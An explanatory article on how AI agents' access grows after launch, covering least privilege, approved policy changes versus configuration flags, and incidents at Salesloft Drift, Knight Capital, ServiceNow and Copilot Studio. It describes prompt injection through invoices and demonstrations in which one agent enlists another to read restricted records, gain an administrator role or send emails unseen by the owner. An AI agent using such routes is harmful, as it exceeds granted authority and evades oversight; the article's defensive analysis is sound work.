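# Widening an AI agent's scope after launch: recorded policy changes, trust review and accountability

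## Scope, blast radius and the difference between a flag and a policy

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans and acts through tools towards a goal. Companies connect agents to their purchasing, accounting and customer systems, and to agents that other companies run. An integration is a standing connection that lets an agent use another system or exchange data with another agent. Somebody usually reviews an integration for one job before it goes live, and later the business wants it to do more. The company can make that change through a reviewed and recorded decision, or one engineer can switch on a setting. The choice affects how much damage a hijacked agent can do, and whether anyone can establish afterwards who allowed the change.

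Suppose a manufacturer buys parts from a supplier, and its agent sends purchase orders to the supplier's agent and gets invoices back. Exchanging those documents is the launch use case, the job for which the two companies first reviewed and approved the integration. The integration's scope, meaning the actions, data and counterparties it permits, should match that job: creating orders, reading invoices and dealing with this one supplier. Later, an engineer at the manufacturer wants the agent to read the supplier's bank balances too, so that it can check before a large order whether the supplier has the cash to buy materials. The supplier might agree, perhaps in return for earlier payment. But bank balances are very different from invoices, and nobody who approved the integration had them in mind.

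### What an integration permits and what the agent normally does

The blast radius of an integration is everything that someone could read, change or damage by misusing the agent or its credentials. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), deputy security chief at the AI company Anthropic, sizes it as scope times severity. Scope is whether an attacker could reach one file or the whole organisation, and severity is whether the result would be an annoyance, a data exposure or a true incident. Access to bank balances raises both. A leaked invoice reveals some prices, but a competitor could use a leaked balance to work out how long the supplier could survive a price war.

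A blast radius calculation has to start from what the integration permits, because an attacker has no reason to stick to what the agent normally does. Suppose the buyer's agent reaches the supplier's finance system with an OAuth token, a credential that lets one application use another on a company's behalf within listed permissions. Whoever set up the connection gave the token access to the entire finance system, perhaps because the system offered nothing narrower. The agent reads forty invoices a day and nothing else, so its activity log looks the same as that of an agent with a narrow token. But a thief who copies the token can immediately read the balances, the payroll and every other customer's payments. In this case the engineer's new setting changes how the agent uses its scope but doesn't widen it, because the scope has covered the whole finance system since the first day.

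An agent's habits can also change when its permissions do not. Clinton describes an agent that helps Anthropic's staff respond to security incidents. It could read production logs, post messages in Slack and draft documents. In November 2025 the company moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent then found the root cause before any human had arrived and messaged another agent, which could write code, to ask for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it reached production. This is one company's account of its own system, and the incident ended well, but it is strong evidence against treating an agent's past behavior as a limit on what it will do. It also shows that an agent with a modest permission, such as posting messages, can bring about whatever other agents will do on request.

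The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) contains a scenario similar to that of the buyer's agent. Six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote the guidance, and CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May. The scenario is invented, but each step in it is ordinary. An organisation lets an agent handle procurement approvals and messages to vendors. To reduce friction, it grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it evaluates those permissions only at deployment. An attacker later compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action runs under the trusted agent's identity.

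### Least privilege, and who can change it

The standard remedy is least privilege, one of eight design principles for controlling access to stored data that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It holds that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also helps with accountability, because investigators have fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege. If only one integration can read the supplier's balances, an inquiry into a leak can start there.

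Least privilege still allows someone to be given more access. The paper's opening part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, gives the example of an airline whose reservation clerks can make and cancel bookings but cannot print a passenger list. The airline withholds the list so that a police request for one goes to the correct level of management. The bank balances call for the same treatment. The refusal sends the question to someone with the standing to answer it. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary term for this arrangement is "prescript", a rule that people must follow before access, which gives a person a chance to judge whether the access is needed.

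The same part of the paper warns against looking only at current permissions. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could read a file, one checks whether O'Hara has access, can change who has access, can change who may make that change, and so on. In the case of the buyer's agent, if any engineer can edit the setting that governs access to balances, then every engineer can gain access to them, and so can anyone who steals an engineer's login. If the agent can edit its own settings, it can remove the restriction whenever it has a reason to.

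Least privilege is also hard to apply to agents. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) compare agents with phone apps in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. An app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs at installation. An agent gets its purpose from a sentence that a user types. Commenting on a software issue requires write access to one comment box, and summarising the issue afterwards requires different access. Under least privilege, an agent's permissions therefore have to change with its task, which makes it important to decide who changes them. A demanding answer, and the one at stake in the bank-balance request, is that access may grow only through explicit authorisation, never because a broad permission granted at launch happens to cover the new request. The six agencies similarly recommend mechanisms that stop an agent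 approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier activities on its own.

### A configuration flag and a policy change

A configuration flag is a stored value that changes how running software behaves without a change to its code. For example, the engineer might switch "read balances" from off to on in a settings file. A policy is a set of explicit rules, kept outside the agent, that determine which requests are allowed. A component called the policy decision point checks each request against those rules and returns "allow" or "deny". Either method can give the agent access to the supplier's balances by the end of the day, but they typically leave different records of the change.

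| | Configuration flag | Policy change |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | Anyone who can edit the settings: often a single engineer, sometimes a script | One person proposes it and another approves it |
| What it states | A name and a value, such as "balances: on" | Which agent may do what, with which data, for what purpose and until when |
| Who sees it | Whoever happens to open the settings | The approver beforehand, and auditors and the affected company afterwards |
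| What record it leaves | The new value, perhaps with a time and an account name | The exact change, the proposer, the approver, the date and the reason |

Engineers rely on flags to switch off a faulty feature in seconds. The protection a flag or policy offers depends more on how changes are approved and recorded than on the file format. A policy that one engineer can rewrite and publish alone offers little more protection than a flag, and changing a flag comes close to a policy change if the system requires a second signature and keeps a history. A flag's lack of detail is harder to fix. "Balances: on" doesn't specify which accounts the agent may read, how far back, or whether it may pass the figures to anyone else. An approver can't judge those limits from the flag because they are set in the program code, which someone can change later without touching the flag.

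### Five parts of a controlled widening

A change is a widening if it allows at least one request the system previously refused, and a narrowing if it only removes permissions. A process that makes widening deliberate has five parts: an explicit list of permitted requests, enforcement outside the agent, a check that detects widening, approval by a second person, and a durable record.

The list blocks anything it doesn't include. A request for a bank balance fails because nobody listed it, so no one had to foresee the request and forbid it. *Basic Principles of Information Protection* defends this default on the grounds that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow something that should have been blocked, which may go unnoticed.

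Enforcement has to sit outside the agent because text can redirect a language model. An invoice might contain a hidden instruction to fetch the balances, and an agent restrained only by a sentence in its prompt may comply. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, puts the controls in the network and in the software that carries out the agent's tool calls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) also calls for an authorization decision at every tool call. It points out that a valid token shows the agent can present a credential, but not whether a person's authority covers this action for this task. Checking only at start-up is not enough, because an attacker can exploit a stored "allow" decision after circumstances have changed.

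A program can detect a widening by comparing the proposed rules with the current ones and looking for requests that only the new rules would allow. In Lee and Lee's *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), every draft policy arrives as a list of differences from the published version, and software marks those that add access. Christodorescu and colleagues go further, calling for policy languages precise enough for formal reasoning about how a new rule changes an agent's overall privilege. A cruder version is already practical for networks. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends alarms on any configuration change that would open an unauthorised connection between zones with different levels of trust.

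Separation of duties, the rule that whoever proposes a change cannot also approve it, comes from another of the 1975 principles. If two people hold different keys to a lock that needs both, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. The rule needs an addition for agents, because an agent may write the draft itself. Lee and Lee allow this, but they let only people publish a rule, which is the step that makes it binding, and they send marked changes to two approvers. In the running example, the approval should include a trust review, in which a person examines the counterparty, its agent and the requested scope. Someone at the supplier must also agree, since the balances belong to the supplier. How reliably such reviewers catch a bad change is an empirical question, and people who approve changes all day may start to do it by reflex.

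The approval record shows who approved which exact change, when and why. Someone could edit a draft between approval and publication, so Lee and Lee tie each approval to a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the draft. If the draft has been altered, it can't be published. The enforcement points should write a separate log of the agent's actions, as in Silverlock's design, because an attacker who can steer the model can also influence its account of what it did.

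### Why narrowing should be quick

The five parts deliberately slow down a widening, but they would do harm if applied to a narrowing. If the supplier suspects that the buyer's agent is compromised, waiting for a second approver leaves the data exposed. Mistaken narrowings are also easier to notice. The accounts department complains within the hour if invoices are cut off by accident, but accidentally exposing balances prompts no complaints because everything keeps working.

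For this reason, several designs let software narrow access by itself. The six agencies recommend protocols that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. In Silverlock's model, reading protected data can trigger the removal of other permissions, such as sending anything to outside addresses, and the system withholds the data until every enforcement point has confirmed the restriction. The lost permissions return only in a newly authorised task. Permanent widening is slower. The system may propose it, with evidence from past runs, but a policy owner reviews the proposal, and it applies only to future tasks. Silverlock is rightly wary of that evidence, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

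Narrowing an agent's scope quickly can also cause harm. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that withdrawing access in the middle of someone's work can severely disrupt it, and a buyer whose agent stops halfway through an order may not know whether the order exists. Restoring access after a false alarm widens the scope again, though it is tempting to do it with one click. Deleting a rule can also widen the scope. If an engineer deletes the rule that masks account numbers, the agent can see them.

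### Three routes by which scope grows

A change to the rules, the labels they refer to, or the tools behind the connection could let the bank-balance request succeed.

Changing the rules is the visible way to widen an agent's scope. For example, someone adds a line that permits the agent to read balances, and a reviewer can see the line.

Changes to data labels are easier to overlook. Many policies refer to data by classification, the sensitivity label on a field. The supplier's policy might let the buyer's agent read "trade" fields but not "financial" ones. If someone relabels the balance field from "financial" to "trade", the agent can read it, although the policy text has not changed. Lee and Lee observe that such an edit looks to an approver like a label correction. In their experiment, a checker that compared only policy text let every relabelling through.

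Tools can change while both rules and labels stay the same. Agents often find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to external services. For example, a policy might permit a tool called "supplier status", run by the supplier, that returns delivery dates. If a later version also returns the supplier's cash position, the same rule now gives the agent access to that too. The tool's description can also change, and agents treat descriptions as instructions for use. Christodorescu and colleagues liken this to a program that loads new code while it runs. Web browsers can verify that an outside script is still the one the site's developer approved, but current agents have no comparably reliable protection. The agencies' partial remedy is an approved list that names versions as well as tools, with regular checks. This helps less when a tool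 runs on the supplier's own servers, because the supplier can change its behaviour without changing the version number.

### Where the experts differ

Lee and Lee favor a fixed scope, in which an agent works within published rules and people must approve any expansion of them. Valente and Zalewski (2026), describing Google's design in *Beyond Zero*, want authority to adjust automatically. An "access bubble" grows and shrinks with current need, above a baseline of static rules. Clinton's practice at Anthropic is closer to light approval with strong checks afterwards, enabling a small group, watching the activity data, then expanding.

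Much of the disagreement is about volume and delay. Valente and Zalewski describe tens of millions of simultaneous machine actions per second, which no staff could approve, and Clinton warns that refusals drive employees to connect agents in secret. But Valente and Zalewski's figure is for requests, and changes to scope are far rarer. Silverlock notes that when people approve a template for each kind of task, the number of policies depends on the number of distinct tasks, not the number of runs. The automatic design also involves people when the data are most sensitive. In Google's own example, an agent cleared for sales reports tries to access a confidential strategy document, and the system requires the user to confirm the request and then seek approval from the team that owns the data. A supplier's bank balance would probably also count as highly sensitive. There is still little experience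 with the automatic approach. *Going beyond zero*, Google's announcement of the design, says industry-wide adoption of continuous authorisation is in its early stages.

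## The Salesloft Drift breach: what one integration exposed

In August 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift to copy customer records from many companies' systems. Drift is an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on a company's website and passes sales leads to its staff. It belongs to Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Many companies that used Drift had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records.

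CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* reports that the attackers got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, as early as March 2025. They later reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems. Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025), dates the data theft from Salesforce systems from about 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers exported large volumes of data and then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token.

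Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. Not all of them necessarily lost data; CyberScoop includes the identity-software company Okta among the 700 or so targets, and the attempt on Okta failed. By September, nearly 40 companies had said publicly that they were involved, and more than 20 of them sold cyber security products.

### How an OAuth token carries its scope

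The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which an administrator or another sufficiently privileged user authorises an outside app to connect to Salesforce. Salesforce then issues an OAuth token, which the app sends with each request in place of a password. Salesforce checks that the token is valid and that the request falls within its permissions, but not whether the request relates to the job the customer bought the app for. With an ordinary token, it also doesn't check who is presenting it, unless the customer has added a restriction. Someone who steals the token can therefore do everything the app could do, without entering a password or completing a second login step.

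Two settings determine how much that is. One is the token's list of OAuth scopes, which are named permissions. Salesforce's *Scope Parameter Values* defines a scope called "api", which lets an app use the logged-in user's account through Salesforce's programming interfaces, including the one for bulk exports. So an app that looks up one contact at a time can hold the same scope as an app that copies the whole database. A scope called "full" covers all data that the user can access.

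The other setting is the permissions of the Salesforce user who authorised the connection. CrankWheel's *Salesforce Integration*, a software vendor's guide for administrators, explains that scopes govern how its app communicates with Salesforce, while the user's permissions determine what the app can see and do. If an administrator who can read everything connects a chat app with the "api" scope, the app can read everything too. If a user who can read only contacts connects it, the app can read only contacts. The scopes are the same in both cases, so a reviewer who checks only the scopes can't tell how much a breach could expose.

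Many apps also hold a refresh token, which they exchange for new access tokens while the user is away. A draft standard at the IETF, the body that maintains OAuth, describes a case where the user approves a broad set of scopes and the server issues an access token for only the immediate task. The refresh token still covers the full set, so anyone who looked only at the access token would underestimate the risk. The Drift attackers also stole refresh tokens.

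An integration can get broad access without anyone choosing to grant it. Workato's *Salesforce*, a guide from a company whose software links business applications, warns that Salesforce grants whatever scopes the app's policies allow if the person setting up a connection leaves the requested permissions field blank.

### Cloudflare's support tickets

Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed timeline of its own loss. It had used Drift to let website visitors contact the company. Drift's *Integration Settings, Mappings, and Errors, Oh My*, an undated customer guide, gives an idea of what this required. Drift sent leads, contacts, chat activity and booked meetings to Salesforce, and on some plans Salesforce sent lists of accounts back. Support tickets were not part of that exchange. Cloudflare may have configured Drift differently, but it's hard to see why a contact form with a chatbot would need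 to read old tickets.

The token could read them anyway. The attackers logged in at 22:14 on 12 August and a second later requested a list of every type of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce system. Over the next two days they counted the accounts, contacts and users, studied how support staff assigned and escalated tickets, and looked up how many requests the system would accept. After almost 48 hours of inactivity, they ran a bulk export on 17 August that copied the text of the support tickets in three minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the export job to hide what they had done. Cloudflare's investigators reconstructed the attack from the remaining logs.

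Cloudflare did not publish the token's permissions, but the attackers' queries show that it could reach at least accounts, contacts, users and support tickets. It is unclear whether the token could also have altered customer records.

The stolen text included subject lines, correspondence and customers' contact details, but no attachments. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put passwords or keys in tickets, but people sometimes paste them in when trying to fix a problem. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its API tokens, which are credentials that let software operate a Cloudflare account. A free-text field is therefore hard to classify, because customers can type anything into it and a label such as "support correspondence" describes only its intended use.

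Cloudflare replaced all 104 tokens and found no sign that anyone had misused them. It also removed all Salesloft software, disconnected every third-party integration from Salesforce, and reconnected them with new secrets and stricter controls. It now changes those secrets weekly. The company replaced credentials for its other third-party internet services too, in case the attackers could use the stolen data to get into them. On 2 September it notified the affected customers and urged them to replace any credential they had ever shared in a ticket.

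Revoking the tokens came too late to protect Cloudflare's data, because the export had finished three days earlier. Cloudflare heard about the problem only on 23 August. The company apologised, said it was responsible for the tools it chose, and wrote that such tools need to be "carefully scoped in what they can access". It did not say who had approved Drift's access to Salesforce, when, or whether that person knew the access included support tickets. Customers therefore can't trace the exposure to a particular decision, though they know which company to hold responsible.

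### Companies that lost less

Okta also used Drift, and the attackers tried its token too. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that the attempt failed because it came from an unauthorised IP address. Okta had configured Salesforce to accept requests only from listed addresses. This works for integrations because an app's servers usually connect from a fairly fixed range of addresses, whereas employees move around. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) says that Drift had declared its address ranges before the attack, and that Salesforce already let customers restrict connected apps by address. Okta credits the same controls with protecting it that autumn, when attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another product that connects to Salesforce.

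Few companies used these restrictions because they are hard to put in place. David Bradbury, Okta's security chief, told CyberScoop that setting them up can take days or weeks of testing and investigation. Every vendor in the chain has to help, and many business applications don't offer the feature.

An address restriction also leaves the token's scope as broad as before. It limits where the token works, which was enough against attackers who connected from rented servers and anonymising networks. It might not have been enough if they had sent their queries from inside Drift's own cloud environment, which they had already entered. Okta also recommends Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which ties a token to a cryptographic key held by the app, so that a copied token is useless by itself. A thief who also took the key could presumably still use the token. Okta sells products that support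 DPoP, but Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual review of security incidents, recommends it too.

Zscaler, another security company, had stopped using Drift in July for reasons unrelated to security, but its Drift token still worked when the attackers struck in August. Zscaler had planned to retire the token by the end of that month, after making sure that nothing still depended on it. The attackers used it to take customers' contact details, licensing information and the text of some support tickets. Sam Curry, Zscaler's security chief, told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed the company's security questionnaire. Such a questionnaire is a trust review whose value depends on the vendor's security holding up, whereas a limit on the token would have applied even after Salesloft's security failed.

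Some companies lost less because the token gave access to less. The attackers also stole tokens for Drift Email, which connected Drift to mailboxes. Larsen and colleagues found that these tokens opened only the Google Workspace accounts that customers had set up for Drift, and no others in the same company. *Salesloft Drift Breach*, a website that tracks companies' disclosures, lists several similar cases. The software company Elastic had one exposed mailbox and no loss from Salesforce. Dynatrace, which doesn't use Salesforce for support tickets, lost only business contact information. CyberArk lost contact details and account summaries but no tickets, which might reflect narrower permissions or what the attackers chose to copy.

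### Breadth without a widening

Nothing in the accounts from Google, Cloudflare, Okta or Zscaler suggests that anyone widened Drift's scope after launch. The breach is evidence of the harm a broad grant can do, not of a failure in a process for approving changes. Such a process might have made no difference. If Drift's token covered support tickets from the first day, nobody had to request access to them, so there was no change for a second person to review.

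Broad grants like this don't appear to be unusual. Google's *M-Trends 2026* reports that investigators at Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found integrations that needed minimal access but held broad privileges. One was meant only to read logs but could also delete stored data. The report gives no rate, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. It recommends granting only the specific scopes an integration needs, reviewing them periodically, and automatically revoking permissions unused for a set period. Periodic reviews, unlike approval of later changes, can catch access that was too broad from the start.

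The case also shows little about how AI agents behave. The attackers didn't have to trick Drift's language model, because they could use the stolen tokens to send requests straight to Salesforce. Better instructions to the chatbot or a filter on its tool calls would not have helped. Only a check at Salesforce could have stopped these requests. Parts of the attack on Salesloft are also still unclear. When CyberScoop spoke to the two security chiefs in September 2025, Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account or how they extracted the tokens.

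A similar breach followed in June 2026 at Klue, a market intelligence company whose product also connects to Salesforce. At least five cyber security firms confirmed that it affected them, according to *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026). *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) names Tanium among the companies whose data was exposed. The Drift attackers had reached Tanium's Salesforce system ten months earlier.

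### What a narrower grant would have saved

Least privilege for a Salesforce integration is practical, and some vendors already document it. *What Salesforce integration architecture and permissions do you recommend?*, a guide from the customer-support software maker Pylon, recommends creating a dedicated Salesforce user for Pylon's core integration. That user needs permission to create and edit accounts and contacts, but only to read users and the organisation's own entry.

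If Cloudflare had connected Drift through a user with those permissions, the export of support tickets would have failed, and the correspondence and 104 API tokens in them would have stayed private. The same is probably true of the ticket text taken from Zscaler and others, if they also used Drift only for sales enquiries. The ticket text was the most damaging part of the theft because the attackers were mainly looking for credentials.

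A token limited to the sales chat agent's job would still have exposed many contact details, because the agent has to work with names, email addresses and phone numbers. Attackers can use such details to write convincing fraudulent emails. A company could reduce this loss by letting the agent add new contacts without reading old ones, but then the agent couldn't recognise a returning customer.

Elastic's email integration had about as little access as such an integration can have, since it could only read the incoming mail of one account. A small number of those emails still contained credentials that might have worked, and Elastic had to replace them. Limiting access would be even harder for a company whose chat agent answers support questions, because the agent might need the ticket text to do its job. For that company, the restriction on network addresses would have mattered more than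 a narrower scope.

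## Settings that changed what a system could do: Knight Capital, ServiceNow and Copilot Studio

The damage at Knight Capital followed directly from a change, whereas Drift's token reached Cloudflare's support tickets without one. Knight was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a flag that started new software on seven of its servers started old, broken software on the eighth. The firm traded by mistake for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

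Knight's failure is a precedent from ordinary software. Its system contained no language model, and nobody attacked it. The failure is unusually well documented because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, investigated it. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) sets out the findings. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying them.

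### How one flag started two programs

Knight's order router took each customer's order, called a parent order, and sent it to exchanges as one or more smaller child orders. A flag in the router switched on a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg, if switched on, would keep sending child orders even when the parent order was complete.

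In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, which was due to start on 1 August. The code reused Power Peg's flag. Knight planned to delete Power Peg so that setting the flag to "yes" would start the new function instead. From 27 July, it installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician did not copy the code to one of the eight servers, which still had Power Peg.

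On 1 August, orders arrived with the flag set to "yes". Seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that exchanges had already filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others. It lost an average of about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. The prices of 37 of the stocks moved by more than ten percent, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

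Knight's staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers. Those servers also had Power Peg, and the flagged orders that kept arriving now started it there too. The flag was still set to "yes", but removing the new code had changed what it did.

### What a second person could have caught

Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation, and the router team had no written procedure for installing code, although other groups at the firm had one. The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and prevented the incident. The SEC was judging in hindsight, but its claim is plausible because the check would only have involved comparing the software on eight servers. Reviewing the flag alone would not have helped, because its name and value were correct and the fault was on a server that the reviewer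 had no reason to check.

Knight missed other chances to prevent or limit the loss. From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not act on them. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. Someone had to notice that the account was over its limit and decide what to do, and the firm had no procedure for halting the router. If the limit had blocked orders automatically, it would have capped the loss regardless of what the flag had activated.

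Before the incident, Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls, but they mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that each worked as intended. They didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. The firm fixed that system but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

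Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets. The rule holds the firm accountable and requires its chief executive to certify the controls every year. Responsibility for the individual decisions is harder to trace, because the order attributes the missed server to one unnamed technician and does not identify anyone who approved the reuse of the flag.

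### ServiceNow: agents that could enlist one another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks and other internal services. Its AI product, Now Assist, includes agents that can hand work to each other. In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that an agent with a harmless job could get a more powerful agent to do a task that nobody had authorised. The Hacker News reported the findings that November.

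This was possible when three conditions held, and ServiceNow's defaults met all of them. The language model had to support "agent discovery", and both available models did. The agents had to belong to the same team, and the platform automatically teamed agents that an administrator deployed to the same chat assistant. Each agent also had to be discoverable, which it was by default when published. An administrator who published one agent to sort tickets and another to edit records could therefore let the first use the second without considering whether it should.

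In Costello's main test, an account that could create support tickets but not read other people's obtained the text of a ticket it wasn't allowed to read. In other tests, a user gained the administrator role, and emails carried the contents of records out of the system. ServiceNow's protection against malicious instructions was on throughout.

The possible damage depended on the tools of every agent on the team and the permissions of whoever had started the conversation, neither of which appeared in the setting. By default, the agents ran with that person's permissions. In the main test that person was an administrator, so a ticket-sorting agent could trigger actions with an administrator's authority.

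These were demonstrations on a system that Costello had set up, and AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents. The attacks worked only where tools could act without a person's confirmation. ServiceNow offers a supervised mode in which a user reviews each action first, but a system-wide property, "false" by default, can override it. If someone sets the property to "true", any agent with at least one unsupervised tool runs all its tools unsupervised, including those individually set to supervised.

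AppOmni did not report missing logs, and Costello wrote that comparing an agent's original task with the tools it then used would usually reveal a diversion fairly quickly. An investigator could therefore probably find out what the agents had done. Finding out who had decided that they could work together would be harder, because the default settings allowed it without anyone having to decide.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. The software worked as designed, but a customer who accepts a default hasn't necessarily approved what it permits. AppOmni's main remedy was to split agents into teams, each with only the agents needed for one kind of task, so that an agent that reads outsiders' text cannot call one that changes records.

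ServiceNow has also tightened its controls over each agent. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, writes in a post for customers that anyone building an agent must now specify who can discover and use it, and whose permissions it runs with. Since December 2025, the builder must also set a "role mask", which limits the agent to some of the user's roles. Administrators still make an agent discoverable by turning on "Allow" and choosing the assistants in which it can be discovered, according to ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer* (2026), which gives much the same instructions as the 2025 version. ServiceNow's *Agentic AI security and governance* (2026) describes logs of what each agent did and which data it accessed, and *Agent traceability and monitoring* (2026) describes tools for checking whether its safeguards are working. Customers can now limit and trace an enlisted agent more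 easily than in the tests, but somebody still has to choose sensible teams and roles.

### Copilot Studio: a connection the owner could not see

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building agents. In 2025, Microsoft added connected agents, a feature that lets one agent use another's abilities. If one team has built an agent that sends well-formatted official emails, others can reuse it instead of building their own.

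Zenity Labs, part of a company that sells security software for agents, reports in *Connected Agents* that the setting was on in every new agent. It opened an agent's knowledge, tools and conversation topics to other agents in the same environment (the workspace where a company keeps a group of agents and their data). In Zenity's demonstration, somebody else's agent connected to a company's customer support agent and used it to send emails from an official address. The email tool ran with its owner's credentials, so the messages appeared to come from the company's support staff.

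The support agent's activity tab didn't show these calls to its owner, and Copilot Studio had no screen listing the agents that had connected to the support agent. The only visible record was in the log of the agent that made the calls, which an attacker would control. *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors* (Underhill, 2025) therefore slightly overstates the problem in saying that the connections left no visible audit events.

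Zenity advised companies to assume that anyone on the internet could anonymously reach an agent with this setting on. That is a cautious assumption, because someone would first have to connect the agent to another one that was open to the public. Microsoft's *Connect to an existing Copilot Studio agent* adds that the agent's owner must have published it, and that whoever makes the connection must own the agent or have shared access to it. Sharing is a limited safeguard, though, because an employee who shares an agent so that a colleague can correct its instructions also lets the colleague connect another agent to it when the setting is on.

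Neither Zenity nor Underhill quotes a reply from Microsoft. Despite the criticism, Microsoft still told customers as of April 2026 that any agent could connect to another in the same environment unless its owner turned the option off. By November, in *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* (2026), Microsoft was warning administrators more generally that permissions suited to an agent's first use case may become excessive as the agent gains new capabilities or connections.

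### Why the effect can grow after someone sets the flag

In all three systems, the flag held a single bit, and its effect depended on things that people could change without touching it.

| System | What the flag controlled | What determined its effect | How the effect could grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight's order router | Whether to run a function | The code installed on each server | Staff removed the new code, and the old code ran on more servers |
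| Now Assist | Whether other agents could discover an agent | The team's tools and the user's permissions | An administrator adds a powerful agent to the team |
| Copilot Studio | Whether other agents could connect to an agent | The agent's tools and the people with access to it | The owner adds a tool or shares the agent with someone else |

The number of possible connections also rises faster than the number of agents. If every agent can call every other, *n* agents have *n*(*n* − 1) possible connections, counting each direction separately. Ten agents have 90, and an eleventh adds 20 more, for a total of 110. Team boundaries and sharing rules reduce the number, but the people who approved the first ten agents could not have reviewed connections to an agent that didn't exist yet. Companies are adding such connections quickly. In spring 2026, Microsoft began a general release of several features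 for connecting Copilot Studio agents with agents built elsewhere, including in Fabric, its data platform.

Suppose the manufacturer in the running example puts its purchasing agent on a platform where agents in a team discover each other. In January, the team contains nothing sensitive. In June, the credit department adds an agent that reads suppliers' bank balances, which suppliers have disclosed for credit checks. The purchasing agent can now get a balance by asking the new agent, whereas the same request would have failed in May. Its scope has widened, although nobody has edited the purchasing agent, its token or its settings. A reviewer who compared its settings in May and June would find no difference, and software that detects widenings automatically would miss the change too unless it took the whole team into account.

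### A flag that can only narrow

The manufacturer can keep the balance flag without letting it grant access on its own. The supplier and two people at the manufacturer approve a policy that sets out what the agent may read. The policy decision point allows a request only if the policy permits it and the flag is on.

| Does the approved policy permit the request? | Flag | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | On | Allow |
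| Yes | Off | Deny |
| No | On | Deny |
| No | Off | Deny |

An engineer can cut off access to the balances by turning the flag off. Turning it on has no effect unless a policy permits access, so a mistaken click or an engineer's stolen login cannot create a permission. Turning an approved permission back on still widens the agent's scope, but not beyond what the approvers have already accepted. One engineer could reasonably restore access alone after a false alarm, with a note of the reason, but if a break-in was suspected, a second person should confirm that the danger has passed.

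The design fails if a flag's meaning can change, as Knight's did. Each flag should refer to one approval record and to the exact version of the rule that the record covers. A server without that version would refuse the request instead of running whatever version it had. The approval also needs an end date. Knight's flag revived Power Peg after nine years out of use, and a permission that the supplier agreed to for one season's orders shouldn't come back the same way.

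If a flag removes a restriction, as ServiceNow's property for overriding supervised mode does, the company should put that exception in the policy, where a change needs approval. The policy must also name the agents and tools it covers. If it permits the purchasing agent to use "any agent in its team", the flag will still switch on a larger permission whenever an agent joins the team.

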